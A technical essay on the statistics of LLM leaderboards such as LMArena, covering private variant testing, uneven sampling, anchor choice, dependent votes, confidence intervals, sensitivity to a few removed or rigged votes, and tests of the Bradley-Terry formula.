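*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that LMArena sampled models very unevenly. On its busiest day in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles in the paper's data. The highest daily share for a single model was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. If 100 models appeared equally often, each would take part in 2% of battles, since each battle has two models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

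Extra battles make a model's rating more precise and give its maker more of Arena's prompts, but they don't directly raise the rating. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, which is close to the combined 38.6% for the two groups of open models in Singh and colleagues' estimate.

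The prompts are valuable because some of them recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about human votes on Arena. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, although Arena-Hard's prompts do come from Arena.

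Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that had practically stopped appearing on Arena, while its official list of retired models had 47. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" warns that retiring models from Arena could split the network of comparisons into groups with no battles linking them. In its simulation of seven models and 2,000 battles, a dense schedule recovered the true order, while a sparse one misplaced four models. Because the simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry formula, a sparse but connected schedule would recover the order with enough votes, so the errors must come from chance or from a split in the network. Nobody has shown such a split in Arena's data. Arena still counts the old battles of retired models, so retirement prevents new links without removing existing ones.

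### Testing in private and publishing the best

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. A company could keep the results private and publish only the model it preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. These counts are approximate because they identified each model's developer by asking the model who had made it.

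The highest of several noisy scores overstates the true rating on average, even if all the models are identical. Suppose $M$ identical models each receive a score equal to their shared true rating plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The highest score then exceeds the true rating by $c_M s$ on average, where $c_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $c_M$ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Against evenly matched opponents, $s$ is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ Elo points after $n$ votes without ties. The table gives the average inflation in Elo points.

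| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

LMArena reports a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, in a simulation based on real Arena data. That is close to the 14 points in the table, and the formula gives 11.5 if 35% of the votes are ties counted as half-wins. LMArena calls the effect minimal, but it is larger than the 7-point gap between the top two text models in November 2026.

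Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits that noise when it publishes only the higher score.

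Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best is genuine. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the winning score is on average

$$c_M\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

above the average of the group. Luck accounts for a share $s^2/(\tau^2 + s^2)$ of that lead. With ten variants, 3,000 votes each and $\tau$ = 20 points, the winner scores 32 points above the average, of which 29 are real and 3 are luck.

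Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on the assumed spread of the scores. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 requires a spread of 65. Noise after 3,000 votes has a spread of only about 6 points, so nearly all of the simulated gain would come from finding a better variant.

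LMArena considers it a service to let companies test several variants of a model and publish the score of one, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The published score may be almost accurate. But a company that tests ten variants can choose the one Arena's voters like best, while a rival that tests only one has to guess what they will prefer. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. A comparison of two companies' top entries therefore partly reflects how many variants each company tested.

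Votes cast after a variant is chosen aren't biased by the choice, so the excess in its score shrinks as they accumulate. With ten identical variants and 3,000 test votes each, the published score starts 10 points too high. If the test votes stay in the fit, 3,000 new votes reduce the excess to 5 points, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to 1. Discarding the test votes would remove the excess entirely.

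### What Arena changed afterwards

In its reply, LMArena promised to list retired models openly and to state that every company may test several variants. It also planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel. The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced in September 2025 has no minimum number of parallel tests and no fixed number of new votes.

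Arena now keeps a public list of models retired from battles. If a company wants a score published before a model's release, Arena requires written confirmation that the tested model is the one the company will release. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

Singh and colleagues asked for two stronger rules: a published limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena has adopted neither for unreleased models. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena reports the model's results only to that company. Arena's minimum for a stable rating is 1,000 votes, and luck affects a rating most at that minimum, although Arena says it typically collects more votes.

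### One opponent for everyone

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard have the most uneven choice of opponents, because they compare every model with a single anchor model. A Bradley-Terry fit then only converts each model's win rate against the anchor into points. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly true and the number of prompts were unlimited, the models would rank in the same order whichever anchor was used.

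Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how the choice of anchor affects a ranking, using 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five judge models each compared every pair on every prompt, for 866,250 comparisons in all. The researchers then used each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the ranking. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs, and the two differed on the order of 5 of the 231 pairs. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 pairs ordered differently. All the anchors' rankings were much further from Arena's human ranking. Qwen3 32B's was the closest, differing on about 21% of pairs, while o3's differed on about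 34%. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

Very strong and very weak anchors work poorly because their results are too predictable. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts can't help rank the others. Lopsided results also make ratings noisier. After 750 prompts, the standard error is 13 points for a model that wins half its comparisons with the anchor and 21 points for one that wins a tenth.

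Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate how often two models get different verdicts on the same prompt when both are compared with the same anchor. The share was 45% with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest of all the anchors. Detecting that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which the verdicts differ takes 617 such prompts. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and nearly 1,400 with o3, so the benchmark is too small even with the best anchor.

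The study doesn't separate this noise from the failure of the formula. A model may also be unusually good or bad against a particular anchor, and adding prompts wouldn't correct that. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when there are only two or three, and otherwise choosing a mid-ranked anchor. Finding one requires a rough ranking, which a small trial with several candidate anchors can provide.

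## Dependent votes and the uncertainty of a rating

A Bradley-Terry fit treats every vote as independent evidence. If 3,000 votes come from 300 people, they may contain less evidence than 3,000 votes from 3,000 people. The ratings are usually still about right, but their confidence intervals are too narrow.

### Independence and exchangeability

Votes are independent, given the two models in each battle, if the result of one vote doesn't change the chances in any other. They are exchangeable if every order of the same results is equally probable. Votes can have either property without the other. Suppose one person votes ten times on A and B and always picks the same model, but nobody knows in advance which. Her votes are exchangeable, because reordering ten identical results changes nothing, but they are completely dependent, because the first vote reveals the other nine. Now suppose 1,000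 strangers vote once each while A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 50%. Their votes are independent but not exchangeable, because A is more likely to win the earlier votes than the later ones.

Dependence usually leaves the estimate alone because expected values simply add up. If A has probability $p$ of winning each vote, its expected win rate over $n$ votes is $p$, however the votes are related. The variance of that win rate $\bar y$, however, includes a term for every pair of votes:

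$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_t \text{Var}(y_t) + \sum_{s \neq t} \text{Cov}(y_s, y_t)\Big].$$

With independent votes the second sum is zero, which leaves the familiar $p(1-p)/n$. If the votes come in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between votes in the same group, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

If 300 people cast ten votes each, a correlation of even 0.05 between votes by the same person multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1.45, so the 3,000 votes are only as informative as about 2,070 independent ones. If each person votes the same way all ten times, they are only as informative as 300.

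### Where dependence comes from

Some people vote often on Arena, which by January 2024 had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or 2.7 each on average, according to LMSYS. Arena draws a new pair of models for each new prompt, so the same person rarely judges the same two models many times. This limits the dependence between votes. In a small panel of experts, the same person is more likely to judge the same pair repeatedly.

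Different people also submit the same prompt. If a thousand people ask for a joke and one model always tells the same good one, its thousand wins are weak evidence about its other answers.

A benchmark can also use one answer in several comparisons. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four models each wrote one research proposal for each of 200 sets of literature, and comparing every pair of proposals within a set gave 1,200 results. Each proposal took part in three comparisons, so a single bad one could give its model three losses. Treating the 200 sets as independent, rather than the 1,200 comparisons, made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider. With intervals 27% wider, the 1,200 comparisons give about as much precision as 740 independent ones. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

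Coordinated votes also change the estimate itself. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed Arena's top ranks. It also cites work showing that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer, so hiding the models' names is only a partial defense.

In 2024, LMSYS built a test to detect suspicious users. It measures how unusual each of a user's votes is compared with past votes on the same two models, then combines the results. LMSYS tried it on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 suspicious users. LMSYS reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged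 users who were in fact suspicious.

### How many votes a small difference takes

A 52% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 14 rating points. To get a 95% confidence interval that extends $h$ on either side of the win rate, one needs

$$n = \varphi\,\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

votes with a winner, where $\varphi$ is the factor by which the variance exceeds that of independent votes. For two evenly matched models and $h$ = 0.02, this gives 2,401 votes when $\varphi$ is 1.

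If A's true win rate is 52%, the interval from 2,400 votes will on average just reach 50%, so it has only about an even chance of excluding 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes twice as many votes.

| Goal, in direct battles between two models | φ = 1 | φ = 1.13 | φ = 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate to within 2 percentage points (14 rating points) | 2,400 | 2,700 | 4,100 |
| 80% chance of detecting a 52% win rate | 4,900 | 5,500 | 8,400 |
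| Win rate to within 1 percentage point (7 rating points) | 9,600 | 10,900 | 16,400 |

The larger factors come from Arena's own votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, compared each pair's results with the fitted win rates using Pearson's chi-square statistic:

$$X^2 = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,p_{ij})^2}{n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}.$$

The goodness-of-fit statistic divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of pairs minus the number of free parameters) should be about 1 if the votes are independent and the Bradley-Terry formula is right. A higher value is called overdispersion. The ratio was 1.71 in Arena's public log up to August 2024 and 1.13 in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

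These factors combine the effects of dependence and misfit, and misfit alone could explain them. If a pair's true win rate differs from the fitted one by $\delta$, the pair's expected contribution rises by about $n_{ij}\,\delta^2/[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})]$. The 2024 fit had about 430 votes per pair, so a typical error of 2 percentage points would add 0.69. With about 90 votes per pair in 2025, the same error would add 0.14, so the lower factor that year doesn't show that voters had become more independent. The possible misfit also makes 4,100 a cautious budget for direct battles, because a count of wins between two models doesn't depend on the formula.

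Comparing two models through their results against other opponents takes more votes than comparing them directly. If A and B meet only evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known precisely, each needs about 4,800 votes to estimate the gap between them as precisely as 2,400 direct battles would. Indirect estimates can also be biased when A and B are versions of the same model. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between closely related models with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents had an error of 2.5 points no matter how many votes were used.

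### Four ways to compute an interval

In 2023, Arena averaged 1,000 shuffled Elo runs and took its first confidence intervals from their spread. LMSYS later acknowledged that these intervals were too wide. The intervals measured the uncertainty of a single run, but the published average was much more stable.

Shuffling also measures the wrong kind of uncertainty, because it shows how much the ratings depend on the order of the votes rather than how much they would change with different votes. With K = 4 and a long record of votes between two equal models, shuffling gives an interval of about ±51 points for the gap, however many votes there are. The actual sampling error after 10,000 votes is ±7 points. With a tiny K, the shuffled interval would be too narrow, and with a Bradley-Terry fit it would have zero width, because order doesn't affect the fit.

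The bootstrap, which Arena adopted in December 2023, refits the ratings to many random resamples of the votes and takes the middle 95% of the results. This measures sampling error properly if the votes are independent.

When votes aren't independent, one can resample whole groups of them, such as all the votes from one person or on one prompt. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of about 37,000 runs of AI shopping advice, resampled its 50 prompts and got appreciably wider intervals than from resampling individual observations. The right group depends on the conclusion. Bakshi and colleagues wanted to know whether votes between related models are unusually one-sided in general, so they resampled whole families of models, which gave wider intervals than resampling pairs or voters.

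A formula can replace all this refitting. Let $x_t$ be the row of the regression for vote $t$, with +1 for one model and −1 for the other, and let $g_t = x_t(y_t - p_t)$, where $y_t - p_t$ is the difference between the result and the prediction. With one rating fixed, the variances and covariances of the others are approximately

$$V = H^{-1}\Big(\sum_t g_t g_t^{\top}\Big)H^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,x_t x_t^{\top}.$$

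Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator because the observed errors sit between two copies of $H^{-1}$. It remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. To allow for dependence, one sums $g_t$ over each voter's votes before multiplying. Ten identical votes from one voter between two equally rated models then contribute $(10 \times 0.5)^2 = 25$ to the middle term, rather than the $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$ they would contribute if independent.

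LMSYS chose the sandwich formula over the bootstrap in 2024 because its intervals were smaller in large samples. In simulations, the sandwich intervals contained the true ratings about as often as they should. But the simulated votes were independent, so the simulations couldn't be used to detect problems caused by dependence between votes. The intervals in the basic example of LMArena's current code can't account for this dependence, because the example doesn't load data on who voted.

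The width of a model's interval also depends on its opponents, because lopsided results make ratings noisier, as they do with very strong and very weak anchors. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that rates judge models, uses the sandwich formula with grouped results. Its top model has 1,959 ± 80 points, while a model in a more closely contested part of the table has 1,695 ± 47.

Grouped methods need enough groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against formulas based on the normal curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they also fail for small sets of grouped questions. *CoArena* (2026), a proposal for rating AI agents, gives a made-up example with five agents and 211 votes from 211 judges. If three judges had cast all the votes, its rules would have forbidden publishing any interval.

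### Rank spread and overlapping intervals

Arena reports a rank spread next to each model's rank, which gives the best and worst rank the model could hold given all models' confidence intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread |
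|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,500 | 1,494 to 1,506 | 1 to 2 |
| Y | 1,490 | 1,484 to 1,496 | 1 to 3 |
| Z | 1,480 | 1,474 to 1,486 | 2 to 3 |

X could be second, because Y's interval reaches 1,496 and X's goes down to 1,494. It can't be third, because all of Z's interval is below its own. (Arena's published formula for the worst rank doesn't exclude the model itself. Taken literally, it would put Z as low as fourth out of three.)

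Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. X and Z are tied by that rule because both could rank second, even though their intervals are 8 points apart.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough test too. The standard error of the gap between X and Y is

$$\text{SE}(R_X - R_Y) = \sqrt{s_X^2 + s_Y^2 - 2c},$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the standard errors of the two ratings and $c$ is their covariance. An interval of ±6 points means a standard error of 3.1. If the covariance is zero, the 95% margin for the gap is 8.5 points, so the 10-point lead of X over Y is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. The intervals would separate only at a gap of 12 points.

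The covariance between two models' ratings is rarely zero. If X and Y both played mostly against the same poorly measured opponent, an error in that opponent's rating moves both ratings up or down together and doesn't change the gap between them. Each model's interval also depends on the anchor, because a model whose rating is fixed at 1,000 has an interval of zero width. The gap and its standard error don't depend on the anchor, so one should calculate those when comparing two models.

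If all 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard were equally good, testing each of the 90,951 pairs this way at the 5% level would find about 4,500 differences that don't exist. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses Holm's correction to prevent this. To count as significant, the smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. A model's best rank is then one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Sargent and colleagues use the covariances to find a single threshold for all the gaps.

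Arena's simpler rule works fairly well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarizes a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues that intervals from a rule of the same form contain a given model's true rank with approximately the stated probability. But this guarantee covers only one model, and people usually read the whole list. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculated intervals corrected for this from a public set of Arena votes. They matched Arena's rank spreads for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

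### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In a set of 57,477 early Arena votes, removing two swapped first and second place. In those two votes, one of the top two models had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the result is so far from the prediction.

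*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to cover reversing and adding votes. The table shows how many vote changes it took to replace the top model in each study.

| Set of votes | Total votes | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
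|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Either search may miss the smallest set, and the studies may treat ties differently, which could explain the difference between 18 and 179 for WebDev Arena. Adding votes also works, and nine were enough on the human Arena votes.

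Removing two votes could change the leader only because the top two models were practically level, which a confidence interval for the gap would also show. Even a real lead can be erased by someone who chooses which votes to remove. If A wins 5,100 of 10,000 battles against B, its lead is two standard errors, yet removing 200 of its wins (2% of the votes) produces a tie. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 2,000 wins, or 0.2% of the votes. The percentage of votes that must be removed to erase a barely significant lead therefore shrinks as the number of votes grows.

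This matters for the comparison with MT-Bench, where changing the ranking required removing 2.7% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert voters and carefully designed questions. But it also has few votes and only six models, which may differ more in strength, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the experts made the difference.

Random errors in the votes do much less harm than deliberately chosen changes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes to the Arena votes barely affected the overall order. They also tested how many chosen changes would make the lower of two neighboring models overtake the other with clearly separated confidence intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average as overtaking alone, but removing only 19 votes was enough for the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena. Confidence intervals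 account for chance in the votes but offer little protection against someone who chooses which votes to change.

Removing a whole model can change the rankings more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its battles, 6.2% of the total, from the Arena votes, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places.

### Chance in the answers themselves

A language model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to a list of probabilities, so it can give a good answer to a prompt one time and a bad one the next. On Arena, every battle gets fresh answers, so this variation is part of the noise in each vote. When a benchmark stores one answer per prompt and compares it many times, all the comparisons of that answer share the same random draw.

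*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving all models the same random numbers when they sample tokens. Two models with the same probabilities then choose the same token, so chance can't favor either one. On tests with right and wrong answers, this coupling doesn't change the expected difference in scores, but it reduces the variance of the difference if the models tend to succeed and fail together. Coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples than independent sampling when the models were very similar.

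Coupling can even change the ranking in pairwise comparisons. In their example, there are two prompts, each with one good and one bad possible answer, and two answers of the same quality tie. The models' chances of giving the good answer are as follows.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
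| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The top-ranked model changes from model 3 to model 1 when the answers are coupled instead of independent. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage may come from the randomness in how models generate answers.

However, the reversal depends on how one counts ties. These win rates include only outright wins, and coupling turns many wins and losses into ties. On each prompt, it reduces a model's wins and losses against a given opponent by the same amount, so if a tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the average scores are 50.4%, 49.6% and 50.0% with either method, and model 1 is first both times.

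They also compared six Llama models on 500 real questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With independent answers, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it shared first place, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled answers, the original was clearly ahead, at 36.7% to 35.6%. The reported margin of ±0.2 points is too small to include the variation from the choice of questions. Coupling requires access to the models' token probabilities and, in its simple form, a shared vocabulary, so it is most useful to developers comparing versions of one model.

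### Intervals for ratings from judge models

When a language model replaces the human voters, a rating based on many battles can be very precise and still wrong. *JudgeArena* (2026) used a judge model to decide 2,000 Arena battles among 20 models. With the default judge, the ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average. Resampling the battles can't reveal this kind of error, because the judge's bias is the same in every resample.

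Kargi and Salinas measure the bias on models that already have human ratings. For each one, they divide the judge's error by the bootstrap standard error. They then find a multiple $\hat q$ large enough to cover about 90% of these models, and give a new model the interval

$$R_{\text{judge}} \pm \hat q \times \text{SE}.$$

With ordinary win-or-loss verdicts, conformal prediction produced intervals with a median width between 132 and 261 points, depending on the judge.

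Much of that width comes from discarding information. The judges score both answers, but a 9-to-8 win and an 8-to-2 win produce the same verdict. This exaggerates the gaps between models, so strong models get ratings that are too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas instead turn the score difference $s$ into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-\beta s})$, and fit $\beta$ to human votes. With $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of one point counts as a 62% chance of winning and four points as 88%. The average error across eight judges fell from 45.9 to 17.9 rating points, and the median widths fell to between 74 and 143.

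Even the narrowest of these intervals, about ±37 points, is wider than the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The 90% guarantee also holds only on average over models, and only if a new model is exchangeable with the ones used to measure the bias. Kargi and Salinas warn that changes in prompts, model families or time can break this condition. An obvious case is a new model that is stronger than all the earlier ones, which is also a case where people most want a quick rating.

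## Testing whether one score per model fits the votes

The Bradley-Terry formula reduces tens of thousands of win rates to a few hundred ratings, and tests on Arena votes show that it gets some of those win rates wrong. The errors barely change the models' ranking, but they distort the predicted odds between closely related models, such as two versions of the same model.

### From an order to exact win rates

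In the earlier example, A beat B in 60% of their battles and B beat C in 60% of theirs, so the formula required A to beat C in 69.2%. Weaker assumptions allow a range of win rates for A against C.

| Assumption | What it requires | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | The higher-placed model wins at least half its battles with any lower one | 50% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | It also does at least as well against every opponent | 60% or more |
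| Additive log-odds (Bradley-Terry) | The log-odds of A against B and of B against C add up to those of A against C | 69.2% |

Each assumption implies the one above it. The weak form is enough to order the models sensibly, but converting a rating gap into a win rate with the usual table requires additive log-odds.

Other formulas also use one score per model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) defines a broader class in which the win rate is any increasing function of the difference between two scores. Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal curve, which gives A a 69.4% win rate against C, compared with 69.2% under Bradley-Terry. The choice of curve matters more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%.

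Getting the same order from several methods doesn't show that one score per model fits. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) ranked eight sources of data dashboards, seven of them language models, from 3,325 verdicts by a judge model. The Bradley-Terry formula, Thurstone's curve and plain average win rates all gave the same order. But the eight sources form 28 pairs, which makes 3,360 possible comparisons across the benchmark's 120 tasks, so nearly every pair met on every task. When all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by average win rate even if the true win rates contain a cycle.

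### Cycles

Suppose three models form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 67% of battles, and all three pairs meet equally often. Each model then wins half its battles overall, so all three get the same rating and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is wrong by 17 percentage points, and more votes would make the ratings more precise without reducing this error. If A and C never met, the fit would put A 246 points above C and predict that A would win 80% of their battles, when it would actually win 33%.

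Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model, whose choices can form cycles when its pooled answers follow several coherent orderings.

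Chance also produces cycles. If three models are equally good, each pair's majority is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three weak models, GPT4All 13B Snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and ChatGLM, in 33,000 early Arena conversations. The data covered 20 models, so each pair had about 174 votes on average and a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the cycle.

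A test may find no significant cycles only because there are too few votes to detect them, so that result isn't strong evidence that an order exists. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and looking for enough evidence to reject that assumption.

Suppose each pair has met 100 times, and A beat B 60 times, B beat C 60 times and A beat C 69 times. These results could come from a true cycle only if C is really at least A's equal, or if B is really at least A's equal and C at least B's. The test statistic measures how badly the votes fit whichever of these two explanations fits better. Here it is 8.05, above the 5% threshold of 4.23, so the votes support a transitive order. With the same percentages but only 50 battles per pair, it would be 4.03, below the threshold.

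On a longer list, every triple has to pass, so the most closely matched triples determine how many battles are needed. If the higher-placed model won 51% of the battles in every pair, each pair would need about 10,600 battles. The test also requires the same number of battles for every pair, which Arena's schedule doesn't provide.

### The likelihood-ratio test on Arena votes

Tang and colleagues tested the full formula, including its exact win rates, on their 1.49 million Arena votes. Their test checks whether extra information improves the predictions by more than chance would:

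1. Swap the order of the two models in a random half of the battles, so that any advantage of being listed first cancels out.
2. Split the votes at random into two halves, and use the first half to construct two extra columns of data.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry regression to the second half, once without the extra columns and once with them.
4. Double the reduction in total log loss. If the formula is right, this number follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a large value is improbable.

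For Arena, the extra columns came from a model that allows cycles. It gives each model two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and predicts the log-odds of *i* beating *j* as

$$u_i v_j - u_j v_i.$$

If the numbers for A, B and C place them at evenly spaced points on a circle, each model beats the next by the same margin, as in rock-paper-scissors. Adding these columns improved the fit enough to reject the Bradley-Terry formula at p = 0.001.

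Tang and colleagues had first used the two models' ratings from the first half of the votes as the extra columns, and that version did not reject the formula on Arena. This is weak evidence for the formula, because those columns could reveal almost no misfit. The regression can already choose any difference between two ratings, and the random swapping removes any effect of their sum. After allowing for two attempts, the second version's p-value would still be about 0.002.

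The order-aware version described earlier, which uses running Elo ratings as the extra columns, rejected the formula far more strongly. Its statistics were 872 and 819 for two step sizes, whereas about 14 is enough for p = 0.001. Changes over time may partly explain these large values.

Even a small error can produce a small p-value. With about 750,000 votes in the second half, reducing the average loss per vote by roughly 0.00001 is enough for p = 0.001. Even the order-aware columns reduced it by only about 0.0003.

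### How a rejected formula can still predict best

Tang and colleagues also used several methods to predict each battle from the earlier ones. The table gives each method's average log loss on Arena and on Hearthstone, a digital card game in which some types of deck tend to beat certain others.

| Method | What it estimates | Arena | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glicko | One rating per competitor, with its uncertainty | 0.6602 | 0.6893 |
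| Elo | One rating per competitor | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| TrueSkill | One rating per competitor, with its uncertainty | 0.6611 | 0.6894 |
| Elo2k | Several numbers per competitor, allowing cycles | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Pairwise | A separate win rate for every pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

On Arena, the log losses of all five methods are much closer to one another than to 0.6931, the loss from predicting 50% every time. Elo's lead of 0.0004 over Elo2k is too small to matter. Allowing cycles improved predictions on Hearthstone but not on Arena, which is more informative than Elo's small lead.

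The total loss is the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight plus regret, which is the extra loss from having to learn those parameters along the way. A wrong formula raises the loss of the best fixed parameters. A flexible method lowers that loss but usually increases regret.

For two nearly even models, a formula whose prediction is always off by 2 percentage points adds about 0.0008 to the average loss. A win rate estimated from the pair's own *n* battles adds about 1/(2*n*), which is 0.005 after 100 battles and 0.0008 after 625. With fewer than 625 battles, the formula therefore predicts better. Tang and colleagues' data has an average of 181 votes per possible pair, but each model took part in about 23,000 battles, so a rating is estimated from much more data than a pair's win rate.

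A test can still detect such small errors because it adds up the evidence from all pairs. An error of 2 percentage points is smaller than the standard error for a single pair, which is 3.7 points after 181 battles. But if all 8,256 pairs had 2-point errors, their combined chi-square statistic would be nearly 19 standard deviations above the value expected if the model fit.

On Arena, even the best Elo2k fit in hindsight was hardly better than the best single score per model, so cycles seem to play a very small part in the votes. Errors made while learning the ratings don't explain why Elo2k fails to help there, because each model has plenty of battles. Good average predictions don't guarantee a correct order. In the earlier chain of five models, the ratings matched every observed win rate but misplaced two models.

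### Why near-copies are different

Bakshi and colleagues started with a theory that pairs of closely related models would fit badly, rather than using the votes to find which pairs did.

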